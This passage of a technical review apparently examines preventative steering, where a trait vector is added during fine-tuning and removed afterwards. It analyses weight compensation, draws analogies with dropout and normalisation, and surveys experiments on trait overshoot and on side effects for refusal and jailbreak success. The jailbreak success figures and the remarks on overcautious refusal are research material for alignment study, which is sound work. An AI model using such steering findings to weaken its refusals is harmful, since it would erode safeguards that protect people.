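where F(x) contains the features computed inside the MLP and δW is the trained update. With a squared error, δW starts to grow in proportion to RFᵀ, where R holds the error at each token and F the features. A trainable steering matrix grows from the same errors. On real data the strongest directions of the two nearly coincided, so they mostly learned the same thing twice. In six of nine combinations of model and dataset, training both together scored below the better of the two alone, usually by a small margin. Forcing them into perpendicular directions usually helped.

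With preventative steering, the vector can't change, so only the weights can react. The model of Adila and colleagues gives the direction of the reaction. Suppose that the data call for a shift sv at every token and the training code adds εv. Every column of R then contains (s − ε)v, and these columns contribute

n(s − ε) · v μ_Fᵀ

to RFᵀ, where μ_F is the average of the features. This is a rank-one update of the kind described above. It reads the average feature and writes along v, towards the trait if ε is below s and away from it if ε is above s. The conclusion that the free-bias model reached thus carries over to a layer that has only matrices, at least at the beginning of training.

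### Subtraction, insensitivity and gating

Subtraction, insensitivity and gating all brought the training loss to zero in the earlier example with a gain. In a transformer, they differ in which layers can implement them and in how the model behaves afterwards.

| Solution | Layers that can implement it | After the offset is removed | If the offset is added again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction: the weights produce −εv | Any | The model overshoots | It acts as after plain fine-tuning |
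| Insensitivity: the weights stop responding to v | Only those after the injection | No overshoot, but less information along v | Little changes |
| Gating: the weights detect the offset and respond only then | Only those after the injection | A second behaviour, which training never tested | The trained behaviour returns |

The second column follows from the order of the computation. Grant and colleagues add their vector after layer 20 of 28, so the first 20 layers never receive it. These layers can learn to write −εv into the stream, but they cannot do so only when the offset is present, so the subtraction remains at deployment. (If the model generated its own training texts while steered, these layers could get information about the offset from the words.) Grant and colleagues' one-step test suggests that these layers do learn to subtract, because only their weights can turn the activations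 at the steered layer away from the evil vector.

The last eight layers have more options. Ignore for the moment that normalisation rescales the stream before each block reads it, and let the first block after the injection add −εv · aᵀ(h + εv). This cancels the offset if aᵀ(h + εv) = 1, and two choices of a show the extremes:

- If a is perpendicular to v and aᵀh is close to 1, the block reads only the text's own activations. It adds −εv with or without the offset, which is subtraction.
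- If a = v/(ε|v|²), the block reads the stream along v. It removes the offset together with any amount of v that came from the text. Without the offset, it removes only the text's part, which is insensitivity.

For a sycophancy vector, that lost part might include information about how flattering the conversation has been so far. The trait score can still fall a little if the original model had a positive average along v, but the fall wouldn't grow with ε as overshoot does. Little information is lost if a component of the offset lies where ordinary activations hardly vary, because a can then read that component alone. A large component of this kind is less likely for a persona vector, because a persona vector is a difference between ordinary activations.

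The model could also become insensitive to v without erasing it if the matrices in later layers stopped responding to its direction, but that would mean changing five matrices in each of eight layers. The offset would also still reach the final matrix, which LoRA usually leaves frozen and which turns activations into token probabilities. Adding a correction to the residual stream once, soon after the injection, would take far less coordination.

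Distance from the injection matters for subtraction too, because later layers transform the offset. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the shift from a trained vector was nearly the same at all tokens one layer later, with a cosine to the average shift of at least 0.8. It then became less uniform, though the cosine stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the end. A constant correction therefore works best close to the injection or near the output, and a correction in later layers need not resemble −v. Attention does keep one part of the shift constant. If every position's value (the vector that attention passes on) contains the same extra term, the output contains it too, whatever the attention weights are, because they sum to 1. Researchers may therefore see no change in activations at the steered layer even though a later layer subtracts the offset.

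Gating needs a nonlinearity, which the MLP has. An MLP unit could stay near zero for ordinary text and become active only when the stream's component along v is larger than text alone would produce. The threshold would again have to come from the near-constant aᵀx. This works well only if the offset is large compared with the natural spread along v. Whether real models learn such a switch has to be tested experimentally.

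Gradient descent probably mixes subtraction and insensitivity in the later layers. During training their average input is μ + εv, so the bias-like part of the first update reads both. Once the offset is gone, the share of the correction that remains is

μᵀ(μ + εv)/|μ + εv|²

If μ and v are perpendicular, this share equals |μ|²/(|μ|² + ε²|v|²). An offset half as long as the average activation leaves 80% of the correction in place, one of equal length leaves 50%, and one twice as long leaves 20%. In the layers before the injection, the share is always 100%. As the coefficient increases, overshoot should keep growing if these earlier layers do most of the cancelling, but should grow and then shrink if the later layers do.

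## What do dropout and normalisation show about removing something at test time?

Removing a fixed offset at test time makes a network run under different conditions from those it trained under. Dropout and batch normalisation also create this kind of mismatch. Researchers understand both cases well because they know exactly what changes at test time, so comparing them with a fixed offset can show which features of the offset cause trouble when it is removed.

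### Dropout corrects the mean but not the variance

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. For each training example, dropout switches off each hidden unit (an intermediate value in the network) with probability one half, so no unit can rely on another being present. At test time, all units are active.

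Suppose that a unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and that the total should be 10. With dropout removing half of the inputs, training settles on weights of 0.2, rather than the 0.1 it would have reached without dropout. The doubled weights compensate for the steady reduction in input during training. At test time all 100 inputs are present, so the total is 20 instead of 10. Hinton and colleagues therefore halve the outgoing weights before testing.

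As a general rule in *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues multiply a unit's outgoing weights by p at test time if it stayed active with probability p during training. Equivalently, the surviving activations can be divided by p during training. Before fine-tuning an already trained network with dropout, they multiply its weights by 1/p so that each unit's expected output stays the same. This is the closest parallel to steering, because dropout is introduced into a network that already works. The rescaling removes the average error immediately, so gradient descent has no average error to correct. The equivalent for a fixed offset would be to subtract εv immediately after adding it, which would undo the steering.

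Rescaling corrects the mean but not the variance. If a unit has mean c and variance v, and the surviving activations are divided by p, then

variance in training = (c² + v)/p − c²

variance at test time = v

With c = 0, the variance at test time is p times the variance in training. With c = v = 1 and p = 0.5, the variance falls from 3 in training to 1 at test time.

*Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that arises when dropout comes just before a batch-normalisation layer. The layer divides by a standard deviation stored during training, which is too large at test time, when dropout is switched off. If the activations have mean zero (c = 0) and dropout removes half of them (p = 0.5), the layer's output at test time has only 71% of the spread that the next layer received in training. Such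 errors can grow from layer to layer.

Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A PreResNet network had an error rate of 23.73% without dropout and 32.45% with half of the units dropped before batch-normalisation layers. They then ran the training images through the finished network in test mode and stored the new means and variances, without changing any weights. The error fell to 26.57%, so outdated statistics had caused about two-thirds of the increase. In a much wider network, where dropout had raised the error less, they caused only about a fifth. The rest may come from dropout's effect on the weights.

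By contrast, a fixed offset shifts the mean at the injection layer and leaves the variance there unchanged, because every token receives the same vector.

### Batch normalisation can overshoot without learning

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. For each feature, the layer subtracts the mean over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, the layer replaces the batch mean and standard deviation with averages collected during training, so that the output for one example does not depend on the others in the batch.

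Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and add a constant 3 to it throughout training. The batch mean is now 3, and the layer subtracts it. The rest of the network gets the same numbers as before, so the constant has no effect on the loss or on any gradient. Ioffe and Szegedy themselves leave out the bias before such a layer, because the subtraction would cancel it. But the stored mean is now 3. After the constant is removed, an input of 0 gives

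(0 − 3)/1.5 = −2

and every other output is also 2 lower than it should be. Many networks then apply a function that sets negative values to zero. If the feature is roughly normally distributed and the learned scale and shift leave it as it is, about half of its values would get through in training but only about 2% at test time.

This overshoot is exact, and gradient descent doesn't cause it. The trained weights are all the same as they would be after training on the same batches without the constant. If fitting the data requires a shift, the learned shift supplies it as usual, and the deployed network again ends at s − ε. The weights don't need to converge for this to happen, but the stored mean needs time to catch up. If the stored mean starts at 0 and moves 1% of the way towards the current batch mean at every step, it has absorbed 63% of the constant after 100 steps and 99% after 440.

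Running data through the network without the constant and storing the new mean would repair it, making it the same as the network trained without the constant. This works because all of the compensation is in one known number per feature, separate from the weights. In a language model, any compensation is in the same matrices as everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, so no one can recompute it separately.

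Even without an added constant, batch normalisation creates a mismatch, because later layers receive activations normalised differently in training and at test time. In *Batch Renormalization* (2017), Ioffe deliberately widened this gap by training an image classifier on batches that contained two images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes. It reached 67% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on randomly mixed batches. He suspected that the network had learned to classify images that share a batch with another image of the same class. When he also paired the test images by class and normalised them with their own batch's statistics, accuracy rose to 76.5%.

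Most of the network's ability was therefore intact but depended on a condition that is absent in ordinary use. Adding a steering vector back after training is only a loosely similar test, because a paired image gives information about the label, while a fixed offset gives none about the text.

Ioffe corrected the activations during training so that later layers receive what they will receive at test time. With this correction, the network reached 78.5% accuracy even when trained on paired images. Preventative steering cannot use this approach because it needs training and test time to differ.

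### RMS normalisation rescales everything else

Language models' normalisation layers work on one token's vector at a time and store no running averages of this kind. They do the same computation in training and in use, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so they cannot overshoot the way batch normalisation does.

Normalisation layers don't remove the offset either. Layer normalisation, the older type, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, which removes the vector's component along one direction among thousands. According to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026), when the normalisation directly follows a linear layer, adjusting that layer's weights can exactly replace the subtraction. Weight matrices can only approximate a fixed offset, however.

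Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMS normalisation, a simpler type that Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It does not subtract anything:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x/RMS(x)

RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared entry of x, and g contains learned scaling factors. Apart from g, the normalisation keeps each vector's direction and gives every vector the same length. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) describes this as projecting every vector onto a sphere.

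Because of normalisation, adding a steering offset can also shrink the original signal. Let h be the residual stream at one token, and suppose the offset is perpendicular to h and equally long. Their sum is √2 times as long as h. Normalisation divides by this larger length, so every component of h reaches the next block at 1/√2, or about 71%, of its usual size. Removing the offset at test time restores the usual size, which is about 41% larger than what the later layers received in training.

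For an offset k times as long as h, the components are multiplied by 1/√(1 + k²). The last column of the table gives the offset's own component as a share of the normalised vector's length.

| Length of offset relative to h | Components of h in training | Growth when the offset is removed | Offset's component in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 12% | 45% |
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 71% |
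| 2 | 45% | 124% | 89% |

For a weak offset, the rescaling is roughly k²/2, which is small compared with the removed offset, but it becomes important as the coefficient grows. The rescaling is the same size for εv and −εv, so a change in behaviour that appears with both signs may come from the rescaling and have little to do with the trait.

Normalisation rescales each token's activations by a different amount, so the offset is no longer the same size at every token. It makes almost no difference at the few tokens with extremely large activations. Any correction that later layers learn therefore has to work for a range of offset sizes.

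These figures assume the weights have not changed. If the layers before the injection instead learn to cancel a fraction q of the offset, the stream is h + (1 − q)εv in training and h − qεv at deployment. If the offset is as long as h and the layers cancel all of it (q = 1), the stream is longer at deployment than in training, and removal shrinks the components of h to 71% of their trained size instead of enlarging them. If the layers cancel half, the stream has the same length in both cases and there is no rescaling.

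The later layers could also respond as they do to dropout, by making their weights larger. LoRA is badly suited to this, because scaling up a whole matrix by 41% means adding 0.41 times that matrix, which usually has a much higher rank than LoRA allows. LoRA could still scale up the few directions that matter most to the loss.

### Noise that averages to zero

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) also disturb a language model only during fine-tuning. Their method, *NEFTune*, adds new noise to the token embeddings at each step, drawing every entry uniformly between −1 and 1 and then scaling the result. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model 29.8% of the time after plain fine-tuning and 64.7% of the time after fine-tuning with noise. Scores on multiple-choice tests of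 knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

Removing the noise evidently did not damage the model. Because the noise averages to zero, there is no constant error for the weights to cancel, and no single vector that would cancel it. The weights can still react in another way. If n is a small noise vector with variance σ² in each direction, the average loss is approximately

L(h + n) ≈ L(h) + ½σ² · (sum of the loss's curvatures)

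Training therefore favours weights whose loss changes little when the embeddings move. This is a mild form of insensitivity, with no preferred direction.

Measurements by Jain and colleagues show that the noise did change the weights. When tested without noise, the model trained with it had a clearly higher loss on the Alpaca data than a model given plain fine-tuning, and a slightly lower loss on a different set of instructions. They interpret this as less overfitting. The model also wrote longer answers, which judges tend to prefer, although Jain and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the gain. So a disturbance with zero mean can still have a lasting effect on behaviour, but that effect isn't the reverse of the disturbance. Varying the steering coefficient at random is a possible remedy for compensation, but the steering would still have a constant part unless the coefficient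 averaged zero.

### Fine-tuning under test conditions

More training can sometimes correct a mismatch that no formula corrects. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) studied a mismatch in image recognition. Training usually cuts out random parts of each image and enlarges them, while testing uses the centre of the image, so an object appears in testing at about 80% of its training size on average. Using larger test images helps. A standard network trained on images 224 pixels wide scored 77.0% when tested at that width and 78.4% at 288 pixels.

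At 384 pixels, accuracy fell back to 77.7%, because larger images also change the range of activations that the final layers receive. Touvron and colleagues first tried a formula that maps the new distribution of activations back to the old one, with limited success. They then fine-tuned only the last batch-normalisation layer and the classifier at the test resolution, which raised accuracy at 384 pixels to 79.0%. In a version that used less compute by training on 128-pixel images, the fine-tuning added 11% to the training time.

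A steered model could also train for a while without its offset, but the outcome would depend heavily on the data. Neutral data should move an overshooting model back towards neutral behaviour. If the data were flattering, the extra phase would be plain fine-tuning and would teach the sycophancy that the offset was meant to prevent. Touvron and colleagues did not have this problem because the same images suited both phases.

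### After-effects in human movement

Overshoot also occurs in human movement. In *Adaptive representation of dynamics during learning of a motor task*, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) asked people to reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot that pushed their hand off course. The force wasn't constant, but it followed a fixed rule. With practice, the movements became nearly straight again, and when the force was then absent, the hand went off course in the opposite direction. This error is called an after-effect. Computational models predict that after-effects mirror the original errors, but when Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022) tested this in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, the mirroring was absent or much weaker than predicted. They suggest that people adapt by aiming at shifted targets, which would mean that good compensation need not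 produce an equal and opposite error. Brains don't learn by fine-tuning, so these studies are an illustration and not evidence about language models.

### Which features matter for a fixed offset?

| Disturbance in training | Average effect | Same for every example? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout without rescaling | Multiplies inputs by p | Only on average | Multiply the weights by p, which leaves a variance mismatch |
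| Constant before batch normalisation | Adds 3 | Yes | Recompute the stored mean |
| Embedding noise | None | No | None needed for the mean |
| Enlarged image crops | Makes objects about 25% larger | No | Fine-tune the last layers |
| Fixed offset | Adds εv | Yes | Add εv back, which also brings back the trait |

If something added during training has a non-zero mean, there is a mean to cancel, and cancelling is easy when the addition is constant because one correction fits every example. Both conditions hold for a fixed offset and for a constant added before batch normalisation. But a batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean whether or not that reduces the loss, while a language model's weights learn to cancel an offset only as far as doing so reduces the loss and the matrices allow it. The batch-normalisation example therefore proves that removing a constant can cause overshoot, but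 not how large the overshoot will be in a transformer.

Preventative steering deliberately leaves out the correction for a fixed offset, although that correction is known exactly. The resulting mismatch between training and use lowers the trait, so any correction that fully removed the mismatch would also remove the benefit. With dropout and batch normalisation, by contrast, the mismatch is a defect to repair.

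## Does behaviour overshoot when the offset is removed?

Behaviour overshoots only if the deployed model shows less of the steered trait than the original model did. Most experiments on preventative steering establish only that the deployed model shows less of the trait than a model after plain fine-tuning. Few could have shown an overshoot, because the original models had so little of the trait that it had little room to fall.

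### Training on data that teach the trait

In Anthropic's original experiments, preventative steering reduced evil, sycophancy and hallucination in models trained on data that would normally teach these traits. Grant and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the persona-vectors training data and scoring method, and added four more traits. A judge scored 200 answers from each model on a scale of 0 to 100, and the table gives the averages.

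| Trait | ε | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | Offset in training, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Hallucination | 9 | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Pirate speech | 2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Answering in Spanish | 2 | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Writing in capitals | 2 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Optimism | 2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 |

Every trait ends lower than after plain fine-tuning. But evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the three traits from the original experiments, stay well above the original model's scores, so none of them overshoots. Pirate speech, Spanish and capitals end at zero, and the original model's scores for them were already at or very near zero. Only optimism ends clearly below its original score.

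Raising the coefficient brings the evil score closer to the original model's score without passing it. In a separate series of runs, Grant and colleagues measured evil scores of 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. On three other models, a coefficient of 9 left evil scores between 12.7 and 23.1, while the original models scored at most 0.2.

Tang and colleagues found much the same for sycophancy and hallucination in three models. The original models show the traits at 4–34%, and plain fine-tuning raises this to 89–100%. At ε = 3, the highest coefficient in the study, five of the six model-trait combinations are still between 59.8% and 94.6%, too high to be overshoots. The only possible overshoot is sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which falls to 27.9%, within the range of the original models. Each figure comes from a single training run.

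These results fit the s − ε formula if the offset supplies less than the shift the data require. They don't show what happens when it supplies more.

### Training on data that do not teach it

Two of the researchers who developed persona vectors ran a more direct test in September 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct medical advice and, separately, on medical answers the model had generated itself. Neither dataset should make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and fine-tuning without an added vector did not. The researchers then repeated the training with each trait's vector added at every layer, over a range of coefficients.

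Sycophancy and hallucination started above zero and were at about zero after the vectors were removed. Evil started at about zero and stayed there. The original model and plain fine-tuning are nearly equivalent baselines here, so the two drops count as overshoot.

The fall in hallucination is more informative than the fall in sycophancy because it was probably much larger. Hallucination fell by about 20 points, from a baseline of about 20 on this model. Grant and colleagues measured a sycophancy baseline of only 1.6 with the same kind of scoring, so if the baseline was similar in the medical experiments, sycophancy fell by only about 1.6 points to reach zero.

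This result is expected if the model learns to subtract whatever part of the offset the data don't require. Here the data require no shift, so the model would learn to cancel the whole offset. If the data showed the trait, the same offset should leave more of the trait after it is removed.

Another experiment by the same two researchers fits this pattern. They taught the model 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, each phrased 20 ways, and this training made it hallucinate more. Steering during training with a coefficient of 1.25 brought the hallucination score back to about 20, its original level, so the offset roughly balanced what the data taught. On the medical data, where there was nothing to balance, the score went lower. The comparison is loose because the coefficients and the training data both differed.

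Subtraction isn't the only possible explanation for the falls on medical data:

- **Insensitivity.** If ordinary answers lean slightly towards the trait, a model that stops responding to the trait's direction will show less of it. This is more plausible when the vectors enter at every layer, because almost every layer then receives an offset that it can learn to ignore. The fall should stop growing once the model ignores the direction, but a score that has already reached zero can't show whether it would have continued.
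- **A general disturbance.** Any large vector might change how the model answers. When Grant and colleagues trained on evil data with a random vector as long as the evil vector, the model kept 98% of the evil that plain fine-tuning taught it, so a random offset did almost nothing. But that test used data that teach the trait, and nobody appears to have repeated it on neutral data.
- **More cautious answers.** A model that more often declines to answer makes up fewer facts. Tang and colleagues found that hallucination steering also made models refuse far more harmful requests, so part of the fall could come from a general reluctance to answer.

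### Removing a trait that the model already has

A model's score has room to fall below its original level if the model shows plenty of the trait before steered training begins. Grant and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a heavily evil dataset, which gave it an evil score of 91.7. They then continued training on the same data. Without an offset, the score was 91.4 after this further training. When they added the evil vector at ε = 2 during training and then removed it, the score ended 61.0 points lower, at about 30.

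This is an overshoot relative to the model at the start of the second training run, though not relative to the original chat model, which scored zero. It is also the strongest behavioural evidence for compensation. The weights had already learned the trait before the second run, so the vector can't have produced this result by preventing them from learning it. The model ended up 61 points less evil because the weights unlearned most of the trait, even though every training example displayed it. Plain training on the same examples did not cause this.

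The result also makes insensitivity and gating less likely to be the main explanation. The model already fitted the data without an offset before the second run. If its later layers had then learned to ignore the vector (insensitivity) or to cancel it only when it was present (gating), the deployed model would have stayed about as evil as before, whereas subtraction would have made it much less evil.

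The fall grew with each increase in the coefficient, from 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 to 88.4 points at ε = 9. If the layers after the injection did most of the cancelling, the fall should eventually have shrunk as the coefficient increased. It didn't, which is some evidence that the earlier layers do much of the cancelling, although the score was almost zero at ε = 9.

Grant and colleagues tried some coefficients on both the original model and one that was already evil. At each of these coefficients, the reduction in the evil model's score was within 2.8 points of the amount prevented in the original model. The final score therefore depended on the coefficient and hardly at all on whether the model started out evil. The one-number model also predicts this, because its loss has the same minimum wherever training begins. A bias that starts at 2 instead of 0 still converges to 2 − ε.

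Inoculation prompting did not have this effect. Grant and colleagues added a prompt asking for evil answers, drawn at random from a bank of three, to each training example. This lowered the heavily evil model's score by only 0.7 points compared with plain continued training, and banks of one to ten prompts lowered it by at most 1.6 points. A single fixed prompt worked better on models with a milder form of the trait. The table gives evil scores after a second round of training on evil data, with the offset or prompt removed.

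| First round of training | Score after first round | Plain second round | Three-prompt bank | Single prompt, average of six | Offset, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 439 updates | 34.3 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| 146 updates | 41.3 | 32.5 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 updates | 35.0 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 2.1 |

Part of each fall in the score happens without any intervention, so the right comparison is plain continued training. In the first row, single prompts lower the score by 4.8 points more than continued training does, and the offset lowers it by 28.2 points more. This is probably because a prompt lowers the loss on evil data, and little loss is left to lower once the model predicts those data well. An offset can push the model too far and raise the loss, so training has an error to correct.

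The effect also occurs with traits other than evil. In models that had learned pirate speech, a second round of training with the offset lowered the score from 87.9 to 12.9, and in models that had learned to write in capitals, from 97.8 to 25.1. It did not lower hallucination, even at ε = 9, which is an exception to the simple model and contrasts with the fall on the medical data. The reason for the contrast is unclear because the two experiments differ in both the data and the number of steered layers.

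Grant and colleagues had only just installed all of these traits, using at most a few hundred updates. A trait from the model's original training may be harder to remove.

### Steering towards a wanted trait

Optimism provides a test of this because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts out optimistic, with a score of 77.7. Grant and colleagues instructed the model to be optimistic while answering 1,000 harmless questions, then trained it on those answers without the instruction. Plain fine-tuning raised the score to 88.7. When they added the optimism vector during training and then removed it, the score was 67.5.

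A developer who added the vector to make the model more optimistic would therefore have made it 10 points less optimistic than the original, and 21 points less than if they had left the vector out. The answers were as coherent as after plain fine-tuning, so incoherence doesn't explain the fall. The standard errors on the original and final scores are 1.0 and 1.3 points, so chance variation between answers is also an unlikely explanation.

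The formula predicts an overshoot here. The training answers come from a model instructed to be optimistic, and the vector is roughly the difference between such answers and neutral ones. Fitting the data should therefore take a shift of about one vector, but the training code adds two. The model went past its starting point in fewer than 100 updates, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that a bias can overshoot well before training converges.

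Two related runs gave similar results, with final optimism scores below 77.7. The score was 66.9 when Grant and colleagues put all the training answers in capitals, and 72.1 when they started from the model that had already reached 88.7. However, all three runs use the same model, the same vector and closely related data, and the random-vector controls concern other traits. This is good evidence that overshoot can happen, but not enough to estimate how often steering towards a wanted trait will backfire.

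Steering away from an unwanted trait should carry the same risk, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would fine-tune a model with a negative coefficient on a known trait vector, then compare the deployed model with both the original and a model fine-tuned without steering. Tang and colleagues trained only with coefficients from 0 to 3. Grant and colleagues measured the loss and gradient at coefficients down to −6, but on the model before fine-tuning.

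However, Grant and colleagues artificially created the kind of push that a negative offset should cause. They fine-tuned the model on harmless answers and forced the gradient to favour evil at every layer and token, without adding any vector. The evil score rose from 0 to 97.7 within one epoch, though the coherence of the answers fell to 47.5 out of 100. The experiment shows that a persistent push along this direction can create the trait even from harmless data. A negative coefficient might have a much weaker effect, because its push would fade as the weights compensated.

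Some tentative evidence points the other way. Casademunt worked on a method that deletes chosen directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning, to prevent misaligned behaviour. In an online discussion, Casademunt describes replacing the deletion with a constant offset made from the average activation along those directions. Subtracting the average recovered most of the method's effect in one model, while adding it did so in another. Both offsets had to be three to five times the size of the average.

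Casademunt suggests that deletion may steer one model away from misalignment and the other towards it. If so, steering a model away from misalignment during training protected it, which we would not expect if the model simply compensated for the steering. But the signs refer to the average activation, so it is uncertain whether either model was steered away from misalignment.

### Has any behaviour actually flipped?

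A flip means that the model starts doing the opposite of what the offset encouraged, and a lower score alone doesn't show this. In the greatest common divisor example, an honest model and a contrarian one would both reject the user's wrong answer of 6, but the contrarian one would object just as readily to the correct answer, 12. Distinguishing the two therefore requires a test that also includes users who are right.

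*Playing Devil's Advocate* shows why it helps to test a model both when the user is wrong and when the user is right. It compares two ways of reducing sycophancy by steering at inference, one using a vector computed from pairs of sycophantic and honest answers and the other using vectors for sceptical characters. Both made models agree less with users who were wrong, but only the sceptical characters preserved accuracy when the user was right. Neither method involves training with an offset, but testing both cases would also show whether a model became contrarian after its offset was removed.

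The other traits have opposites too. The opposite of hallucination might be denying knowledge that the model has, and the opposite of evil might be refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous. The judge scores an answer for evil by how much intent to harm, manipulate or cause suffering it shows. An ordinary helpful answer already scores zero, so an overcautious one can't score lower.

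In the worked example with one number, training on neutral data ended at −1 with ε = 1 and at −3 with ε = 3. A test that reports every negative value as zero would give both models the same score as a model that never moved. A score of zero could therefore mean no overshoot, a small one or a complete reversal. This problem affects most of the traits in the first table, and it is why the evil score stayed at zero in the medical experiments whatever the weights had learned.

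A scale with room for scores to rise or fall would avoid the problem. The LessWrong post *persona cartography charting language model personality* scores five broad personality traits from −4 to 4. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 2 for openness, so its score could rise by 2 points or fall by 6. A fall to 0 would mean that the trait had disappeared, and a fall to −2 would mean that it had reversed.

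By this standard, there is no clear case of a flip so far. Optimism fell below its original level but still averages 67.5 out of 100, so the model became less optimistic without becoming generally pessimistic. However, averages can hide variation. After training with the evil vector at ε = 2, 30% of the model's answers still scored 50 or more for evil, and its ten answers to one question about conflicts between groups ranged from 0 to 90. Some of the answers that scored 0 could be more cautious than anything the original model would write, and the evil score would not show it.

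## Does removal change behaviours that were not steered?

Training with a fixed offset can also change behaviours the developer did not mean to affect. Most strikingly, models trained with a hallucination vector comply with far fewer harmful requests than models given plain fine-tuning. They also show less of the harmless material in their training data once the offset is removed, but their general knowledge barely changes.

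### How cancelling one direction moves another

Side effects are likely when the steering vector overlaps with directions that control other behaviours. Let v and u be two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3, where v is the steered direction and u controls something else. If the offset adds 10 units along v and the weights learn to subtract them, the weights contribute −10v. Along u, that contribution is

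−10 × 0.3 = −3

Suppose the offset has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with u, the direction of a behaviour that was not steered. During training, the offset adds 3 units along u and the weights learn to subtract them. Removing the offset then leaves the model's activations 3 units lower along u. With a cosine of −0.3, they would be 3 units higher. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, which would shift the activations by about 0.16 units. Large side effects therefore require the offset and u to be related in some way.

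Insensitivity would have a weaker side effect than subtraction. If later layers ignored everything along v, an activation along u would keep 1 − 0.3² = 91% of its strength along u. The loss can't exceed 9%, however large the offset, whereas the shift from subtraction grows with the coefficient.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether a steering vector's overlap with the direction for another behaviour matters when steering at inference. They computed a refusal direction for six chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then steered the models with vectors for traits not explicitly tied to refusal, and measured how often a simple jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) succeeded. In five models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction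 correlated with its effect on the success rate, at between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

However, removing the overlapping part of each vector reduced the average effect by only about 15–25% in those five models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers can turn other parts of a vector into refusal-related activations. The cosine therefore predicts side effects well in these models but doesn't fully explain them.

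Overlap also doesn't fully explain the results when the vector is present only in training. Grant and colleagues trained a model on sycophantic data with the evil vector at ε = 5, which lowered its final sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. In the reverse experiment, the sycophancy vector at the same coefficient lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors have similar lengths, and the cosine between them is the same in both experiments, so the training data must also matter. The difference was predictable from the gradients before training. At ε = 5, the evil vector produced a push away from both traits, while the sycophancy vector left a push towards evil at the steered layer.

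### Refusal after training with a hallucination vector

Tang and colleagues tested their trained models on three sets of harmful requests: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that produced a harmful answer (attack success). In each pair, the first number is for plain fine-tuning and the second is for training at ε = 3, with the offset removed before testing.

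| Model | Attack success, hallucination runs | Hallucination score at ε = 3 | Attack success, sycophancy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 | 48 → 48 |

In the hallucination runs, attack success falls by 39 to 85 points, much more than hallucination scores do. Most of this fall happens by ε = 1.25, when hallucination scores are still above 96%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector affects refusal more strongly than hallucination.

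Part of this contrast may arise because hallucination starts close to its maximum, so a large change in the model could have little effect on its score. For example, if the offset divided the odds of both behaviours by 8, a rate of 99% would fall only to 93%, while a rate of 61% would fall to 16%.

The StrongREJECT results follow the same downward trend as the HarmBench results. But even where both approach zero, the Qwen models still comply with many of XSTest's unsafe requests (about 25–30% for the smaller model and 37–43% for the larger one), so the offset doesn't produce refusals of every kind.

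The Llama curve also changes direction, with attack success reaching a low of 14.5% at ε = 2.25 and then rising to 22.0% at ε = 3. We would expect the side effect to grow and then shrink like this if layers after the injection did much of the cancelling. But each point comes from a single training run, so the rise may be due to chance.

Sycophancy steering has smaller effects, and their direction varies by benchmark. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rises slightly, while compliance with unsafe XSTest requests falls from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench attack success ends at its starting level, StrongREJECT falls from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rises from 42% to 59%. Each setting was run only once, so these changes are weak evidence for any consistent side effect.

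### Does the offset protect refusal or push it too far?

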